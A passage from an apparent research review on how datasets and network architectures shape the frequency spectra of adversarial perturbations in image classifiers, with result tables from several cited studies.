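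The group also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images had large margins at high frequencies and still classified 89.7 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent after ordinary training.

When ordinary networks were tested on the filtered images, accuracy was 61 per cent for VGG-19, 47 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27 per cent for DenseNet-121. All three were trained on the same images with the same settings, so their architectures seem to make them depend on high frequencies to different degrees. However, the removed component is not an adversarial perturbation, and differences between single training runs could account for part of the gap.

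### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions perturbed to increase the current network's loss. In *Hold me tight!*, this training increased margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, the perturbations used during training were almost entirely low-frequency, so training on low-frequency changes had made the network less sensitive to high-frequency ones.

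A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. An MLP could separate the classes in two ways. Along one direction, the classes alternated in narrow bands 10 apart, and along another they differed by a small shift ε. For ε below 0.2, the MLP used the bands and almost ignored the shift. At an ε of about 0.5, it suddenly switched to a flat boundary that separated the classes by the shift.

The switch reduced the margin, since a boundary midway between the bands would be 5 away from the images, while the shift allows a margin of at most about 0.5. The MLP has no directional bias, so its bias toward simple boundaries is enough alone to make it sensitive to small changes. Conversely, perturbing the training images can hide a small feature like this one and make the network invariant to it. The paper cites Tramèr and colleagues (2020), who argue that such excessive invariance explains why adversarial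 training lowers ordinary accuracy.

The frequency reversal also allows a comparison of robustness. The group restricted attacks on the reversed images to exactly the reversed versions of the perturbations allowed on the originals. The two tasks are therefore the same up to a rotation, and a network with no directional bias should do equally well on both. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | Ordinary training, original | Ordinary training, reversed | Under attack after adversarial training, original | Under attack after adversarial training, reversed |
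|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 88.7% | 52.4% | 37.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 54.9% | 42.3% |

Reversing the data's frequencies hardly affects ordinary accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by 13 to 15 percentage points. The perturbations move with the data, from low to high frequencies. These results suggest that the data determine which frequencies the perturbations occupy, and that how well the architecture suits the data affects how robust adversarial training can make the network.

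The evidence for the second part is tentative. The researchers did not tune their settings for the reversed images and warn that the networks might do better with different ones. They also had to approximate the limits on the reversed perturbations. On MNIST, the reversal made little difference to accuracy under attack.

### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequency spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, and that the perturbations are not inherently high-frequency or low-frequency. They took the DCT of the network's gradient with respect to the perturbation and averaged it over many images. For an ordinary ResNet-18, the averaged spectrum leaned towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and towards low and middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

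Attacks confined to one frequency at a time gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better on ordinary networks, while low-frequency attacks worked better after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, the pattern stayed much the same.

Networks also rely on low frequencies more on some datasets than on others. The group trained networks while randomly deleting 90 per cent of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy fell by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Networks are thus vulnerable at low frequencies on the datasets where they rely on those frequencies most.

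Maiya and colleagues obtained similar spectra with VGG-16 and with resized images, and attributed the differences to the dataset alone. But the architectures they compared, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, are both convolutional networks with small kernels, so agreement between them doesn't show that a transformer or an MLP would have the same spectrum.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on both the dataset and the model. Perturbations for a model that takes more information from low frequencies were more concentrated at those frequencies than perturbations for an ordinary model. But a model can acquire this bias from training, so this result alone does not show that the architecture is responsible.

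### Differences between architectures

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compares the spectra of the perturbations that fooled four kinds of small network trained on CIFAR-10. Networks with small convolution kernels had perturbations with the most high-frequency content. Kernels as wide as the image gave a sparser spectrum without this emphasis on high frequencies.

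The comparison also included a fully connected network and a locally connected one, which looks at small patches but uses separate weights at each position. The locally connected network's perturbations had less energy at high frequencies than those of the small-kernel networks, so the extra high-frequency energy requires both small patches and the same weights repeated across the image.

To test which signals each network could learn, the group added a faint pattern to every training and test image. The pattern depended on the class and occupied a low, middle or high band of frequencies. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the pattern, these networks reach about 40 per cent.

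| Network | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolution kernels | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Kernels as wide as the image | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

The strength of the pattern differs between bands, so results can be compared only within a column. Only the network with small kernels made good use of the two higher bands.

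This doesn't contradict the low-frequency preference of most convolutional networks, because that preference comes mainly from pooling, which the small networks' design doesn't include.

Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the effect with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. This explains why a small kernel has a broad spectrum, but not why it would favour high frequencies. The kernel (1, 1, 1), for example, multiplies a constant by 3 and the fastest wave by −1, so it favours low frequencies. Their proof sketch also relies on an upper bound on the network's overall response, which cannot show that the response at high frequencies grows.

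Small kernels therefore seem to allow a network to use high frequencies, and the data determine whether it does. On MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, the group found no difference between the architectures.

Among the larger networks compared, three vision transformers had lower-frequency adversarial perturbations than a ResNet-18 whose training was stopped at a similar accuracy, near 80 per cent. Giving each image patch its own weights in the transformer's first layer lowered the frequencies further. All the networks learned from the same photographs, so these results are good evidence that architecture affects the frequency spectrum of the perturbations.

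The attacks succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images for every network, including the fully connected ones. Directional bias is therefore not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, but success rates this close to 100 per cent can't show whether some networks need larger perturbations than others.

In the same experiments, Ortega Caro and colleagues compared the spectrum of each small network's input gradient with the spectrum of its adversarial perturbations. The rank correlations were between 0.24 and 0.50, where 1 would mean that the two spectra ordered the frequencies identically. They were low even for linear networks, whose gradients don't vary from image to image. The group suggests that this is because an attack needs only some of the features a network uses. The limit on how much each pixel can change probably contributes too, since it makes the attack follow the gradient's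 sign. The average gradient of untrained networks will probably predict the spectrum of a trained network's perturbations less well than that network's own gradient does.

### Testing the ranking itself

These comparisons of frequency bands don't test the NAD ranking directly, because the ranking doesn't simply follow frequency. In ResNet-18, for example, low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations could both overlap with the early NADs.

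The method of *Hold me tight!* would work with NADs in place of cosine waves. One would divide a network's NADs into blocks by rank, find the smallest adversarial perturbation within each block, and check whether margins grow in later blocks. Photographs alone could produce this trend if they vary most along the early NADs. Repeating the search with the same blocks on an MLP trained on the same photographs would show how much of the trend comes from the data.

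*Hold me tight!* points out that an attacker who can only query a network needs fewer queries when searching a small set of sensitive directions. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) had already found that convolutional networks are sensitive to perturbations along single Fourier waves. Computing NADs requires neither the trained weights nor the training data, so if NADs predicted small margins, an attacker could narrow the search by knowing only the architecture.
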